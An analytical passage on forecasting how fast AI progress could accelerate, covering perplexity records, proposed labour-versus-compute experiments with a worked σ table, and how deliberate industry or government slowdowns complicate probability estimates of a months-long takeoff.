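*AI #197*, by Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI has published another possible measure, the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A long series of these scores could show whether pre-training is improving faster than before. It would miss most of what models gain in later training, and converting a fall in perplexity into years of progress would require further assumptions.

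#### Experiments

Better records would still leave some questions open, because staff and computing power have grown together for years. Ho and Whitfill therefore argue that the debate needs experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest one that would give each research team a different amount of labour and computing power.

The differences between teams would have to be large. With equal weight on labour and compute, the formula that Whitfill and Wu use gives these results when the number of chips stays fixed:

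| Increase in labour | Research effort if σ = 0.7 | Research effort if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.38 times | 1.41 times |
| 10 times | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 3.7 times | 10 times |

Multiplying a team's labour by 100 would distinguish the two values of σ, whereas doubling it would hardly do so. Using AI agents for this experiment is much more practical than hiring a hundred times as many people.

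Another experiment could test whether small training runs are enough to develop methods that work on large models. One group would develop methods using only small models, while another could also use large ones. The company would then train large models with each group's best methods. Similar results would suggest that a shortage of chips is less of an obstacle to a takeoff of months, while much worse results from the small-model methods would suggest it is more of one. The test would be expensive, but it would address the main disagreement about compute more directly than data on past spending can.

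### Pauses and technical limits

Progress could also slow because people decide to slow it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written a second essay calling for companies to pace development of the most advanced AI, and has described steps Anthropic has taken on its own. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider a speed limit like the one Ord lists. If such measures kept next year's pace near double, the slower pace would be little evidence that the loop is weak.

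The AI Futures Project had this problem with its own forecasts. Its published material implied that the dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of its forecasters had not allowed for them. Since August it has forecast what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. These forecasts can therefore be too early without being wrong about the technology.

In the worked example, suppose there is a 30% chance that companies or governments slow development enough to keep the pace near double, however fast the loop could otherwise go. If a forecaster can't tell whether they did, a near-double pace lowers the probability of months from 20% to about 13%, rather than 7%. A fourfold pace still raises the probability to 47%, because that pace is possible only if nobody slowed development that much.

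A forecaster who knows about the slowdown should do better than this by judging the loop only on periods when companies were working at full speed. Companies would have to publish the dates of any pause and what it covered, since a company that stops training large models might still let its AI researchers work on algorithms. They would also have to separate pauses from unavoidable delays, because a company short of chips might prefer to describe a slow year as caution.

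Forecasts should therefore give one probability for what the technology allows and another for what will actually happen. If a takeoff of months has a 47% chance without a deliberate slowdown, and a slowdown large enough to prevent it has a 30% chance, the overall chance is about 33%.
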